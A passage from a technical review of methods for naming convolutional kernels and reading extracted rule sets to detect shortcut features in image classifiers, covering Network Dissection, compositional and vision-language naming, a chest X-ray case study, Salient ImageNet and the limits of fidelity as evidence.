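| NeSyFOLD's score | 4/10 = 0.40 | 6/10 = 0.60 |

NeSyFOLD's score labels this kernel "wall" because the formula does not penalise the wall for extending far beyond the active region, so the score favours large objects. IoU would label it "lamp", since the kernel covers most of the lamp and only a tenth of the wall.

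Padalkar and colleagues checked the names by looking at test pictures that the rules had classified correctly and judging by hand whether the named object was visible in the active region. A name with several objects passed if at least one was visible. The pass rate rose as they widened the margin from 0.05 to 0.2, but a wider margin also puts more objects into each name, which makes the test easier to pass.

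### Network Dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) introduced the idea of naming kernels by their overlap with masks in *Network Dissection*. They combined several labelled collections into one called Broden, whose vocabulary includes 584 objects, 234 object parts and 11 colours, as well as scenes, materials and textures. For each kernel, they set a threshold that only 0.5% of its activations exceeded, across every position in every picture. They then computed the IoU between the active regions and each concept's masks by dividing the total shared area by the total combined area over the whole collection. They counted a kernel as a detector for its best-matching concept if the IoU was above 0.04.

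An IoU of 0.04 is a low cutoff. Two regions of equal size with that IoU share less than 8% of their area. The cutoff is low partly because the activation threshold is strict. If a concept covers 5% of all pixels and a kernel is active on only 0.5%, the IoU can't exceed 0.1, even if every active pixel is on the concept. Still, *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that even the best examples shown reach only about 0.3, and that only a small fraction of kernels in the most interpretable network exceed 0.04. It also objects that overlap doesn't show how the rest of the network uses a kernel.

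Bau and colleagues also asked people to judge the names. Raters saw 15 pictures with the active patches highlighted and said whether a phrase described most of them. For the kernels that people could interpret in the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier, raters accepted 71% of the automatic names and 91% of the names written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%, partly because Broden has few words for simple patterns.

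Bau and colleagues also tested whether single kernels are the right things to name by replacing the 256 kernels of that last layer with random mixtures of them. Later layers can undo the mixing exactly, so no information is lost, but the number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%. Individual kernels are therefore much better candidates for names than random mixtures, though many still have no good name.

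### Formulas instead of single words

A kernel may respond to something that a single word doesn't capture, so Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, used logical formulas to describe kernels, which they call neurons. They studied the 512 kernels in the last convolutional layer of a network trained to recognise scenes, and built formulas from 1,105 concepts using "and", "or" and "not". One kernel got the formula "(water or river) and not blue", which picks out the pixels in each picture that are labelled water or river and aren't labelled blue. The IoU between those pixels and the kernel's active region measures how well the formula fits.

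There are too many formulas to try them all. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) puts a full search in this setting at $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ operations. Mu and Andreas used a beam search instead. It scores all single concepts and keeps the ten best. It then extends each of those with every concept and operator, keeps the ten best results, and repeats this up to a maximum formula length. The search can miss the best formula if the shorter formulas leading to it don't score in the top ten.

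The average IoU rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts. Some increase was expected, since the search can keep a shorter formula if a longer one doesn't help. But some names also became more accurate with longer formulas. One kernel's single-concept name was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. Its ten-concept formula, with an IoU of 0.17, included pitches, baseball fields, tennis courts and other sports grounds but excluded football fields.

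The formulas also helped predict mistakes. Mu and Andreas picked kernels with a large weight for some class in the network's final layer, read their formulas, and edited pictures to match or break those formulas. The kernel for water that isn't blue contributed strongly to "swimming hole". When they made the water in a swimming-hole picture blue, the prediction changed to "grotto", and several other networks trained on the same data made the same mistake. Another kernel contributed to "clean room" but also responded to ice and igloos, so they pasted an igloo into a picture of a corridor, and the network predicted "clean room". The other networks didn't all make this mistake, which suggests it came from something particular to that network rather than a bias in the data.

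These examples are better evidence than overlap alone, because the formula led to a prediction that could have failed. But they are selected examples without a success rate. The edits also affect every kernel that processes the changed region, so they don't prove that the named kernel caused the mistake. If the pasted patch was too small, the model usually still predicted the original class.

A kernel with a clear name can still be harmful. The scene network tended to be more accurate on inputs that activated its well-explained kernels. Mu and Andreas found the reverse in a language model that judged whether one sentence follows from another. The neurons that were easiest to describe often detected crude cues, such as the word "nobody", and the model was less accurate when they were active.

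### Naming kernels with vision-language models

*CoSy* (2024) notes that these methods need pictures with segmentation masks and apply mainly to convolutional networks. Newer methods use models trained on both pictures and text. CLIP, the best known, turns a picture or a phrase into a list of numbers called an embedding, so that a picture and a phrase that describes it get similar embeddings. A basic way to name a neuron is to average the embeddings of the pictures that activate it most and choose the phrase whose embedding is closest to that average.

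This can pick up the wrong part of the picture. Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, describe a neuron that responds to cartons but can get the name "cat", because its top pictures show cats sitting in cartons. Existing methods likewise named a spider-web neuron "spider". Their remedy is to pair each top picture $x^+$ with a contrast picture $x^-$, the most similar picture on which the neuron's activation is below average. For the carton neuron, that might be a cat without a carton. They then remove from the first embedding what it has in common with the second:

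$$v = \phi(x^+) - \gamma\,\langle \phi(x^+), \phi(x^-)\rangle\, \phi(x^-)$$

Here $\phi$ gives the embedding, scaled to length 1, the angle brackets measure how closely two embeddings align, and $\gamma$ sets how much of their shared direction to remove. Setting $\gamma = 1$ removes all of it, which is sometimes too much. One elephant neuron was named "elephant tree", a kind of plant, because its contrast pictures showed other animals and the subtraction removed everything to do with animals. With $\gamma = 0.5$, it was named "African elephant".

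Another approach is to have a language model guess what a neuron responds to and then test the guesses. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) starts with a list of known class names and how strongly the neuron responds to each. A language model proposes a new name, an image generator makes five pictures of it, and the system measures the neuron's average response. The language model then uses the result to make its next guess, and the process runs for ten rounds. One neuron initially named "pool table" turned out to respond more strongly to weightlifting. On average, about a quarter of the names found this way were missing from the standard vocabularies.

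### How good are the names?

There is no answer key for what a neuron detects, so researchers use indirect measures. Bouanani and colleagues used three:

- the neuron's average activation on generated pictures of the named concept, as a share of its highest activation on real pictures;
- the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a random generated picture of the concept activates the neuron more than a random unrelated picture does, where 0.5 is chance;
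- the correlation, over real pictures, between the neuron's activation and another model's estimate of how well the name fits each picture.

With the contrast method and contrast-based candidate names, the AUC averaged 0.90 over four models, compared with 0.85 for a similar method without the subtraction. But the correlation was only about 0.26, so the names account for roughly 7% (0.26 squared) of the variation in activation on real pictures. Mistakes by the model that estimates the fit also lower this figure, but the names clearly leave out much of what the neurons do.

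Which method looks best also depends on the measure. Zaigrajew and colleagues report an average AUC of 0.95 for LINE. On one standard vision transformer, LINE's AUC was 0.94, compared with 0.74 and 0.79 for two older methods. But LINE chooses names by how strongly neurons respond to generated pictures, and the AUC test also uses generated pictures, so it favours LINE. On the two networks trained on Places, an older method had a lower AUC than LINE but a higher correlation on real pictures.

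A name with a high AUC can also be incomplete. If a neuron responds strongly to both cats and cars, "cat" can score close to 1, because few of the unrelated pictures show cars.

### One kernel, several things

Mu and Andreas inspected 128 of their kernels by hand and found that 31% responded to at least some unrelated concepts. Researchers call such kernels, including the one for clean rooms and igloos, *polysemantic*.

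If a kernel responds to both legs and copyright tags, "kernel active" in a rule means "legs or tag", but a label based on the top ten pictures may include only the legs. The rule "if legs, then horse" would then look fine, although a tag alone could make it apply. NeSyFOLD's compound names, such as `house5_building2`, show some of these mixtures. Still, a name with two objects can mean that the kernel responds to either of them, or just that they often appear side by side.

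La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, divide each neuron's activations into five ranges, from weak to strong, and find a formula for each range instead of only for the strongest activations. This describes more fully what makes a rule's condition true, but it means reading five formulas for every kernel.

### One thing, several kernels

Neurons that detect different things can also get the same label. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025), the most common label in one layer of a standard network was "dog", which went to more than 146 of 2,048 neurons. Some of these may detect different breeds or parts of a dog, and the shared label would hide those differences.

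The road program from NeSyFOLD has three kernels named after trees, and one of its rules assigns "forest road" if `trees3` is active and `trees2` is not. In plain English, the condition is "trees and no trees". The two kernels must respond to different things, such as different kinds of tree or different parts of one, but the names don't show what these are. Longer names help distinguish kernels. In Mu and Andreas's network, only 42% of the single-concept names belonged to just one kernel, compared with 97% of the formulas with up to three concepts.

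For someone looking for shortcuts, the bigger risk is that a tag affects many kernels slightly and none strongly. Then no kernel's top pictures would show tags consistently, and tags wouldn't appear in any rule. Mu and Andreas acknowledge that explaining neurons one at a time can't reveal a concept spread over several.

### When the list has no word for the artefact

Methods that choose names from a list cannot name a concept that the list lacks. Bau and colleagues warn that a kernel will score badly if it detects something that Broden lacks. A low score would be a useful signal, but sometimes the kernel gets a misleading name instead. Mu and Andreas found one with the formula "cradle or bus or fire escape". All three have vertical rails, for which there was no label.

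A kernel that detects a copyright tag could be mislabelled in the same way. Suppose it responds only to the tag in the lower left corner of horse pictures, and the available names are for household and landscape objects. The people who drew the masks marked what was in the scene, so the pixels under the tag count as grass, sand or fence. If 70% of the kernel's active pixels are on grass, NeSyFOLD gives grass a score of 0.7 and names the kernel `grass1`. The rule then reads "if grass, then horse", which a reader could take to be about ordinary scenery or, at worst, a mild dependence on the background. If someone tested for that dependence by replacing the grass but leaving the tag, the network might still answer "horse", and they could wrongly conclude that nothing was wrong.

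True IoU would give some protection here. If the active region covers 1% of each picture, grass covers 40%, and 70% of the active region lies on grass, the IoU is 0.7/40.3, or about 0.017. The kernel would stay unnamed under Network Dissection because this is below its cut-off, but NeSyFOLD's algorithm has no such cut-off.

The labelling pictures might also contain no tags, since they often come from a different collection than the training pictures. The kernel would then get its name from whatever most resembles a tag, such as a shop sign.

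This example is an inference, since none of these researchers planted a watermark and then labelled the kernel that detected it, but parts of it have happened. La Rosa and Gilpin used ADE20K's scenes to name the neurons of a bird classifier, and some neurons were named "pool table" and "car". The IoU for "pool table" was 0.33, which is very high for this kind of method, so a good score doesn't guarantee a relevant name. In a survey of 100 people, these explanations scored 1.5 out of 5 for relevance, compared with 4.3 for explanations that used bird pictures and a list of bird concepts.

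La Rosa and Gilpin's method makes the list easy to extend, because the user can type in any words and a segmentation model draws the masks. One neuron in a scene classifier was named "trade name" until La Rosa and Gilpin noticed that its pictures showed shop windows, which weren't on the list. When they added the missing words, the new explanation fitted better. A wrong word does little harm, because the search drops it if it doesn't match the neuron. A user could add "copyright tag" in the same way, but only if they already suspected one and the segmentation model could find it.

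Free descriptions don't need a list, but they tend to focus on whatever dominates the picture, as with the cat in the carton, so they could easily miss a small tag in the corner of a horse picture. Contrast pictures might help, since the tag would be the main difference from a similar horse picture without it. Bouanani and colleagues found a similar case in a model that detects skin cancer. The starting list contained the dataset's eight diagnoses, so it had no name for hair. After a vision-language model proposed more names, one neuron whose top pictures all showed hair got the label "hair shafts present" without contrast pictures and "dense scalp hairs" with them.

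Looking at the top pictures is still the easiest safeguard. A person who sees the same tag in ten pictures can write "tag" without consulting a list. They can also see that `grass1` is active only in one corner of the lawn.

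## How is a rule set read for shortcuts?

Once the kernels have names, a person can check each condition in a rule set. This is easy to do badly because nearly every condition in an accurate rule set predicts the label, so a reader who wants to excuse a condition such as "if grass, then horse" usually can.

### Sorting the conditions and counting the pictures

Four steps make the reading more reliable:

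1. Before looking at the rules, write down which features ought to decide the label.
2. Sort every literal into one of three groups: intended, suspect or unexplained.
3. Count the share of pictures decided by a rule with a suspect literal, and do the same for unexplained literals.
4. Read the negated literals as carefully as the others, because the absence of something can be the shortcut.

A list of intended features written after reading the rules tends to include whatever the rules contain. Writing the list first helps avoid this, and also makes it easier to notice when a feature that ought to matter appears in no rule. In that case, the network may be getting its accuracy from something else.

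The "unexplained" group is for kernels without a clear name. A kernel in this group could be responding to an artefact, so it may matter even if the rules are accurate and the kernel makes no sense.

Take the invented horse rules again, and suppose that kernel 12 responds to copyright tags, kernel 31 responds to legs and nobody can name kernel 7. Someone runs the rules on 1,000 pictures:

| Rule | Pictures decided | Literals |
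|---|---|---|
| If kernel 12 is active, then horse | 90 | suspect |
| If kernel 31 is active and kernel 7 is not, then horse | 360 | intended, unexplained |
| Otherwise, no horse | 550 | none stated |

The tag rule produces 9% of all answers but 20% of the "horse" answers, so it's worth counting a rule's share within each class as well as overall. The unnamed kernel appears in the rule for another 36% of the pictures, which is a good reason to find out what it responds to.

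These counts don't show how often the tag makes a difference, because some of the 90 tagged pictures also show legs. If the reader deletes the first rule and the second still labels 70 of the 90 as "horse", the tag changes the rule set's answer on only 20. Finding out whether the tag changes the network's answer requires editing the pictures.

The last rule contains a hidden negation, because a picture reaches it only if kernel 12 is inactive. All 550 "no horse" answers therefore depend on the absence of a tag. An artefact on the other class would be even easier to miss. If the tags were on the pictures *without* horses, the rules might include "if not kernel 12, then horse", and a reader who looked only for what is present would find no tag in the evidence for a horse.

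Negated literals are also vaguer than positive ones. A kernel that detects legs may be inactive because the image contains no legs, because tall grass hides them, or because the image is too dark.

### A clinician edits the rules

In *From explanation to intervention*, Ngan, Mansouri-Benssassi and colleagues (2024) asked a medical expert to review rules extracted from a chest X-ray classifier. The network, a VGG16, learned to separate healthy chests from those with pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid between the lung and the chest wall. It was trained on 400 frontal X-rays, half of each kind, and validated on another 80. The researchers had first removed images with artefacts or with medical devices hiding much of the chest. This improved the network but also removed some likely shortcuts, so the study can't show whether someone reading the rules would have caught them.

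Ngan and colleagues extracted the rules with ERIC and named each kernel after the part of the chest where it was usually active. A separate model located nine regions, such as the collarbones and the outline of the heart. A kernel got a region's name only if it overlapped that region with an IoU above 0.5 on more than 70% of the pictures. Because these names describe only where a kernel responds, they also compared the kernels' norms with standard measures of image texture to narrow down what each kernel responds to. Kernel QN, for example, responded more strongly when the area around the heart looked smoother, which fits with fluid blurring the heart's edge.

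The first rule set used five kernels:

- ET, on the upper mediastinum (the upper middle of the chest, between the lungs);
- QN, on the outline of the heart;
- EV and OT, both on the right collarbone (clavicle);
- PA, which matched no region.

One rule was "if not ET and not PA, then effusion", so a negated kernel that nobody could explain helped decide the diagnosis. The expert rejected PA, EV and OT after finding no meaningful connection between them and effusion. The replacements were QT and AE, on the left and right hilum, where the airways and blood vessels enter each lung.

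In the table, sensitivity is the share of effusion pictures classified as effusion, and specificity is the share of healthy pictures classified as healthy.

| Classifier | Sensitivity | Specificity | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 95.0% | 97.5% | n/a |
| First rules | 93.0% | 96.0% | 98.2% |
| Revised rules | 93.0% | 96.5% | 97.0% |
| Revised rules, with a different heart kernel | 92.0% | 97.0% | 96.8% |
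| Rules from uninterpretable kernels only | 48.5% | 64.0% | not reported |

The rules' scores change in steps of half a percentage point, which fits 200 pictures per class. The validation set has only 40 pictures per class, which would give steps of 2.5 points. The scores therefore probably come from the training pictures, and the rules might do worse on new ones. Out of 400 pictures, the first rules give a different answer from the network on about seven, and the revised rules do so on 12.

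The revision made the rules easier to defend and barely changed their scores, but it did not change the network, which still contains PA, EV and OT with the same weights. The revised rules are a second description of the same network, and the choice between the two descriptions rested partly on what the expert wanted the network to be doing. It is also a problem that two rule sets can both match a network this closely. A hospital could avoid the collarbone kernels by making diagnoses with the revised rules instead of the network. Retraining the network to follow the revised rules would be a further step.

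The rejected kernels are the most interesting part of the study for someone looking for shortcuts. Ngan and colleagues note that the collarbone region may reveal how the patient was positioned. If very ill patients were more often X-rayed in bed, position would predict effusion without being a sign of it. That would be a shortcut, and the first rules would be evidence of it. Ngan and colleagues don't follow this up, since they aimed to replace such kernels with relevant ones.

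A list of intended features would also have raised the question of why neither rule set has a kernel for the costophrenic angles, the sharp corners at the bottom of each lung. Fluid usually shows in the lower part of the lungs, and doctors look for it at these corners, which were among the nine regions. The network may have found easier evidence elsewhere, or the kernels that respond there may have gone unnamed. The model that located the regions was particularly inaccurate at these corners, although the researchers corrected its mistakes by hand.

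The revised rules also show how much can depend on negated literals. They include:

```
if ET and not QN               -> healthy
if not ET and not QT           -> effusion
if not ET and QT and AE        -> healthy
if not ET and QT and not AE    -> effusion
```

ET, QT and AE tend to be active when the structures in their regions are clearly visible, so "not QT" means roughly "the left hilum looks hazy". Lost detail is a plausible sign of fluid, but other things can cause it too. In one healthy validation picture, whiteness around the point where the windpipe divides had reduced the contrast, ET and QT were both inactive, and the picture was classified as "effusion". A systematic difference in exposure between two X-ray machines could have the same effect, and "not ET" would still look medically plausible in the rules.

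### Switching kernels off

Ngan and colleagues also tested the network directly by muting kernels (setting their outputs to zero) and measuring accuracy again. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found that muting a random 60–70% of the kernels left accuracy about the same, so the network had many more kernels than it needed.

In the 2024 study, about 97 of the 512 kernels (19%) matched one of the nine regions. With only these switched on, accuracy was 94.3%, compared with 96.2% for the whole network. Accuracy with similarly sized random sets of the other kernels levelled off at about 78%, so kernels tied to a region carried more useful information on average.

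But with the named kernels muted and the remaining 81% switched on, accuracy was still 93.0%. This seems to conflict with the failure of the rules made from uninterpretable kernels, which Ngan and colleagues took as a sign that such kernels had learned nothing relevant and might be disregarded. Those rules used a few kernels that almost never matched a region and reduced each one to on or off, while the muted network used hundreds of kernels with their graded values. Many weak signals can add up to a good answer even if no short rule captures them, and Ngan and colleagues themselves conclude from the muting results that useful information remained in these kernels.

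So either group of kernels alone could nearly match the intact network's accuracy, and the intact network may use both. The high accuracy of the named 19% therefore doesn't rule out a shortcut spread over the unnamed 81%.

A second experiment muted all the unnamed kernels plus those for one region. Accuracy fell by at least 4.5 points from the original when that region was the heart outline, the upper mediastinum or either hilum. Muting the unnamed kernels accounts for 1.9 of those points, which leaves at least 2.6 for the region. The revised rules use these four regions, and the network reached 92.0% accuracy with only their kernels switched on. With only the kernels for the collarbones and costophrenic angles switched on, accuracy was 54.8%, close to chance.

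This makes it unlikely that the collarbone kernels could determine the network's decisions on their own, though they could still change its answer on some pictures. Muting EV, OT and PA in the otherwise intact network and counting how many answers change would test this directly, but none of the reported experiments did this.

### Sorting features for a thousand classes

One expert can review five kernels, but ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and the last layer of a common network such as ResNet-50 uses 2,048 features to choose among them. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient Imagenet*, turned the sorting into a task for crowd workers. They didn't extract rules. They read the final layer directly and ranked its features for each class by average contribution. In the notation used earlier for that layer, the importance of feature $k$ for class $c$ is

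$$I_{ck} = w_{ck}\,\bar{a}_{ck},$$

where $w_{ck}$ is the weight and $\bar{a}_{ck}$ is the feature's average activation on training pictures that the network assigns to the class. They used a network trained to withstand small, deliberately misleading changes to its input, because the features of such networks are usually easier for people to recognise.

For each of 232 classes, they took the five most important features, which gave 1,160 class-feature pairs. Workers saw the five pictures that activated the feature most, heatmaps of where it was active, versions of the pictures altered to exaggerate whatever the feature detects, and a description of the class. Five workers judged each pair, and the majority decided whether the feature was part of the main object ("core") or belonged to a separate object or the background ("spurious").

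They judged 1,000 pairs core and 160 spurious. Of the 232 classes, 93 had at least one spurious feature, and for "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt" all five features were spurious. Spurious features were more common in fourth and fifth place than at higher ranks, so a longer list per class would probably have included more of them.

Singla and Feizi tested whether the marked regions mattered by adding noise to them and giving the pictures to an ordinary ResNet-50. Without noise, the network recognised 95.4% of the drakes (male ducks). Noise on any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered its accuracy on drakes by at least 41.5 points, while noise on a core region, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6 points. In 34 of the 93 classes, noise on some spurious region lowered accuracy by at least 20% more than noise on some core region did. The workers had inspected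 a different network, so these results suggest that the two networks had learned similar shortcuts from the same data.

The ranking doesn't show when the network relies on something being absent. Activations in this layer can't be negative, so a feature with a negative weight, which counts as evidence against the class, never makes the top five. If the lack of a fence helped the network recognise some animal, for example, this method wouldn't reveal it. Singla and Feizi also point out that cues without a definite place in the picture, such as a person's gender, may not show up in heatmaps.

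The follow-up, *Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, 2022), covered all 1,000 classes. Workers judged 630 of 5,000 pairs spurious, and these came from 357 classes. The share of spurious pairs was 13%, about the same as the earlier 14%.

Wang and colleagues replaced the noise with a comparison of real photographs. They scored each picture in a class by how strongly it activated the class's spurious features:

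$$\text{spuriosity}_c(x) = \frac{1}{|S_c|}\sum_{k \in S_c}\frac{a_k(x)-\mu_{ck}}{\sigma_{ck}}$$

Here $S_c$ is the set of spurious features for class $c$, and $\mu_{ck}$ and $\sigma_{ck}$ are the mean and standard deviation of feature $k$ on that class. An otter in rippling water gets a high score, and an otter on land gets a low one. Wang and colleagues then compared each model's accuracy on the ten highest-scoring and ten lowest-scoring validation pictures in each class. All 89 models they tried were less accurate on the low-scoring pictures, by roughly 10 to 30 points. The models also tended to do poorly on the same classes (average correlation 0.69), which Wang and colleagues attribute mainly to the models' shared data.

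Using real photographs avoids the objection that noise makes a picture look unnatural. But otters on land may also differ from otters in water in pose and visibility, so the water may not explain the whole gap.

For about 16% of the classes, the gap was reversed. For example, models were on average 54.2 points less accurate on the pictures of car wheels with the highest scores. The spurious feature was the car's body, and models may answer "car" when a picture shows a lot of it. A reader who counts only how often a suspect feature supports the right class would miss this kind of harm.

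### Fewer features to read

These studies read five of 2,048 features per class. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (Wong, Santurkar and Mądry, 2021) suggests that a short list can leave out much of what the decision depends on. Wong et al. measured the accuracy of an ImageNet network using only the ten features with the largest weights for each class, then using only the others. They also built a sparse version of the network's final layer, in which most weights are exactly zero.

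| Final layer | All features | Ten largest per class | Without those ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.0% | 58.5% | 55.2% |
| Sparse | 72.2% | 69.8% | 10.8% |

In the original layer, the features outside the top ten performed almost as well as the top ten, so a reader who inspected only ten could easily miss a shortcut. Ten features accounted for nearly all of the sparse layer's performance.

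To build the sparse layer, Wong and colleagues kept the rest of the network and fitted new final weights $\beta$ with a penalty on their size:

$$\lambda\left(\frac{1-\alpha}{2}\|\beta\|_2^2 + \alpha\|\beta\|_1\right)$$

The first term discourages large weights, and the second pushes many weights to exactly zero. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer features. On ImageNet, 20 to 30 features per class were enough to stay within two points of the original accuracy.

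People also understood the sparse version better. In one test, they saw five features that a network used for an unnamed class and had to pick which of three pictures the network would score highest for that class. They were right 63% of the time with the sparse layer and 36% with the original. Guessing would give 33%.

Wong and colleagues then looked for shortcuts. From each version, they took 1,000 pairs of classes that shared an important feature, and showed workers three pictures from each class that strongly activated it. Six pictures of baseball players have many things in common, so including an unrelated class makes it easier to spot the pattern that activates the feature. The workers described the pattern and judged, for each class, whether it was part of the object or its surroundings. They judged one pattern, a chain-link fence, to be part of the surroundings for "ballplayer".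 When the researchers edited a fence into other pictures, the sparse version classified them as ballplayers.

As with the revised chest rules, this is a reading of a modified classifier, in which the sparse layer replaces the original. Edits of this kind changed the original network's answer only in some cases. Someone checking a deployed network could use the sparse version to find possible shortcuts, but would have to test each one on the deployed network.

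### Rules about a shift in the data

Rules can also help explain why a classifier starts failing on new pictures. In the 2025 workshop paper *Explaining Concept Drift via Neuro-Symbolic Rules*, Basci, Greco and colleagues created such a failure on purpose. They used CelebA, a collection of about 202,000 face photographs that people have labelled for 40 attributes, and trained a network to predict the label "male" after removing all the men with earrings from the data. The network's accuracy was 0.98 on ordinary new pictures but 0.89 on about 1,400 pictures of men with earrings.

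One of the two extracted rule sets imitates the face classifier and agrees with it on about 90% of pictures. Four of its 20 rules require "wearing earrings", and all four output "not male". Each of the nine rules that output "male" requires the absence of earrings. From either group, a reader could predict that the classifier would have trouble with men who wear earrings.

The second set imitates a different model, which separates the new, shifted pictures from ordinary ones. The paper's main example comes from this set: "if wearing earrings and not wearing lipstick and not no beard, then drift". "Not no beard" means that the person has a beard. This rule describes which pictures are unusual, not how the face classifier decides. It also largely restates how the researchers chose the pictures, since earrings, a beard and no lipstick pick out men with earrings. In practice, nobody would know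 in advance what caused the shift, so a rule like this would be a useful lead.

The first rule set greatly exaggerates the problem. It classifies everyone with earrings as "not male", while the network correctly classified 89% of the men who wore them. The rules therefore match the network on only about 11% of these men's pictures, despite an overall fidelity of 90%. The network may rely on earrings somewhat, but beards and other features clearly outweigh them in most cases. Nobody edited the earrings out, so the drop in accuracy could partly come from other differences between these men and the men in the training pictures.

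The rules' conditions also came from human labels rather than from the network's kernels, an advantage that a real check wouldn't have. Basci and colleagues tried two ways of detecting the attributes from the network's features. On the men with earrings, both detectors missed the earrings in essentially every picture. The researchers blame the small size of men's earrings. Another likely reason is that every earring in the training data was on a woman, so a detector could do well by looking for signs of a woman instead. The better detector was right about earrings on 83% of ordinary pictures, but always answering "no earrings" would have scored about 81%. Rules with conditions from these detectors couldn't have been used to identify earrings as the cause.

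### Who decides what is intended?

Singla and Feizi's workers counted a feature as core if it was part of the object. This criterion is easy to apply but can be too strict. A space bar is hard to recognise on its own, so a person would also use the other keys as evidence. All five features for "space bar" may have been spurious by this criterion without being mistakes.

Whether a feature is core or spurious also depends on the class. In Wang and colleagues' study, one feature responded to flowers, which made it core for "daisy" and spurious for "monarch butterfly". Almost 64% of their spurious features were core for some other class. A single list of forbidden features for the whole network would therefore be wrong for many classes, so each literal needs sorting again for every class whose rules contain it.

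Shortcuts are harder to distinguish from legitimate features in medicine. A patient's position changes how the chest looks on an X-ray, so a radiologist may want to know it to interpret the rest of the image. But position would be a shortcut if the model used it as direct evidence of illness. Whether a collarbone kernel is acceptable could therefore depend on the rest of the rule.

Experts can also reasonably disagree about the hilum. The clinician accepted it as plausibly linked to effusion, and the supporting references include two 1970s reports on effusion in patients with sarcoidosis, a disease that often affects the lymph nodes at the hilum. Heart failure can also cause both a hazy hilum and effusion, so one radiologist might accept haze there as useful evidence. Another might object that the classifier should detect the fluid itself, because patients with fluid from other causes may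 have a clear hilum.

A majority vote hides disagreements like this, since 3–2 counts the same as 5–0, and a review by a single clinician can't reveal them. It would be better for two or more people to sort the literals separately and to report the count under each person's sorting. In the revised chest rules, every picture with ET inactive goes through a hilum kernel, so the radiologist who rejects the hilum would count all of those pictures as depending on a suspect literal, and the one who accepts it would count none.

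## How much does agreement between rules and model prove?

Researchers usually support a rule set by reporting its fidelity. But a rule can have high fidelity and still use a feature that the network doesn't, because features that occur together lead to the same answers.

Suppose a network answers "horse" exactly when a picture has a copyright tag, and an extraction method produces the rule "if legs, then horse". Write $S$ for the shortcut (the tag) and $C$ for the intended feature (the legs), each equal to 1 when the feature is present and 0 when it is absent. The network's answer depends only on $S$ and the rule's answer only on $C$, so they agree exactly when $S = C$:

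$$\text{fidelity} = P(S = C) = p$$

Here $p$ is the share of pictures in which tag and legs are both present or both absent. It is a property of the collection of pictures, and any network that classifies pictures by the tag would give the same figure.

If the two features are independent, with the tag on a share $s$ of the pictures and legs on a share $c$, then

$$p = sc + (1-s)(1-c).$$

This is exactly 0.5 if either share is one half, so the false rule does no better than a coin toss.

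In the invented set of 1,000 pictures, the tag and the horse are either both present or both absent in 980. If legs are visible in every horse picture and in no other, the false rule has a fidelity of 98%. It differs from the true rule only on the other 20 pictures. A fresh sample of 100 pictures from the same source would contain two of these on average, and about 13% of the time ($0.98^{100}$) it would contain none.

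Picking the rule with the highest fidelity can even select the wrong one. Suppose kernel 12 detects the tag, but its threshold is slightly too high, so it misses one tag in 20. The rule about kernel 12 then names the right feature and scores lower on ordinary pictures:

| Pictures | Fidelity of "if legs, then horse" | Fidelity of "if kernel 12 is active, then horse" |
|---|---|---|
| The original 1,000 | 98% | 97.5% |
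| The 20 where tag and horse disagree | 0% | about 97.5% |
| 1,000 new ones, 250 of each combination | 50% | 97.5% |

### Measuring fidelity where the features come apart

A network that uses the tag alongside the animal is harder to detect. Suppose it answers "horse" if it detects a tag or legs. The rule "if legs, then horse" now disagrees with the network only on tagged pictures without a horse. Ten of the 1,000 pictures are like this, so the rule's fidelity is 99%. In a collection where only horse pictures have tags, the rule's fidelity is 100%, although the network would call a tagged sports car a horse.

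It therefore helps to report fidelity separately for each combination of suspect and intended feature. Average fidelity over a balanced set would be 75% here, but it would be 100% for three of the combinations and 0% for tagged pictures without a horse.

Some extraction methods for tables of data break up the correlations automatically. *A Quantitative Evaluation of Global, Rule-Based Explanations of Post-Hoc, Model Agnostic Methods* describes one called REFNE, which creates new examples by choosing each feature's value at random from its range, then uses the trained model to label them. In a table with a column for tags and a column for legs, this would produce many examples with tags but no legs. Random pixel values produce only noise, so for images someone has to find or make the missing combinations.

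Edited pictures are especially useful for checking whether the rules correctly show when the network relies on the tag. If the rules match the network on both a picture $x$ and a copy $x'$ without the tag, then removing the tag changes the network's answer exactly when it changes the rules' answer. With a fidelity of 98% on the originals and 97% on the copies, the rules match the network on both pictures in at least 95% of pairs, since mismatches can affect at most 2% + 3% = 5% of them. In those pairs, the rules correctly show whether the network's answer depends on the tag. High fidelity on the originals alone doesn't guarantee this.

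### How much agreement comes from accuracy alone

Two accurate classifiers agree on most pictures even if they work in completely different ways. With two classes, accuracies $a$ and $b$, and unrelated mistakes, their expected agreement is

$$ab + (1-a)(1-b).$$

If the rules and the network are each 98% accurate and their errors are independent, they will agree on about 96% of images. A fidelity (rate of agreement) of 96% would then be no evidence that the rules had captured anything particular to the network.

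Shared mistakes are more informative than shared correct answers, since any accurate rule set agrees with the network whenever both are right. In one example that Townsend and colleagues give for ERIC, the network and the rules both misclassified a forest road with few trees as a desert road. Judging by the rules, this may be because the tree kernels were inactive and the grass kernel was active. In another, both misclassified a street as a forest road because trees hid most of the walls. Pictures like these are the right kind to examine, although these are selected examples and some pictures are so hard that unrelated classifiers would also fail on them.

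### Several faithful rule sets for one network

The two rule sets for the chest X-ray network used different kernels, yet both closely matched the network. This is expected from how the rules are derived. When two kernels are active on nearly the same pictures, a tree-fitting algorithm chooses whichever separates the answers slightly better, and a few pictures can change the choice. The other kernel may then not appear in the rules at all, even if the network gives it more weight.

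The choice of extraction method adds more variation. *A Quantitative Evaluation* compared five methods on the same networks, which were trained on 15 datasets. A smaller check, for someone deciding which literals to take seriously, would be to extract rules repeatedly from different samples of the pictures and record which kernels recur. A kernel that appears in only one of ten runs is a poor basis for any conclusion, though even one that appears every time may be a stand-in for another kernel.

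This freedom also means that someone can select a faithful rule set so that it omits an objectionable feature.

### What the rounding hides

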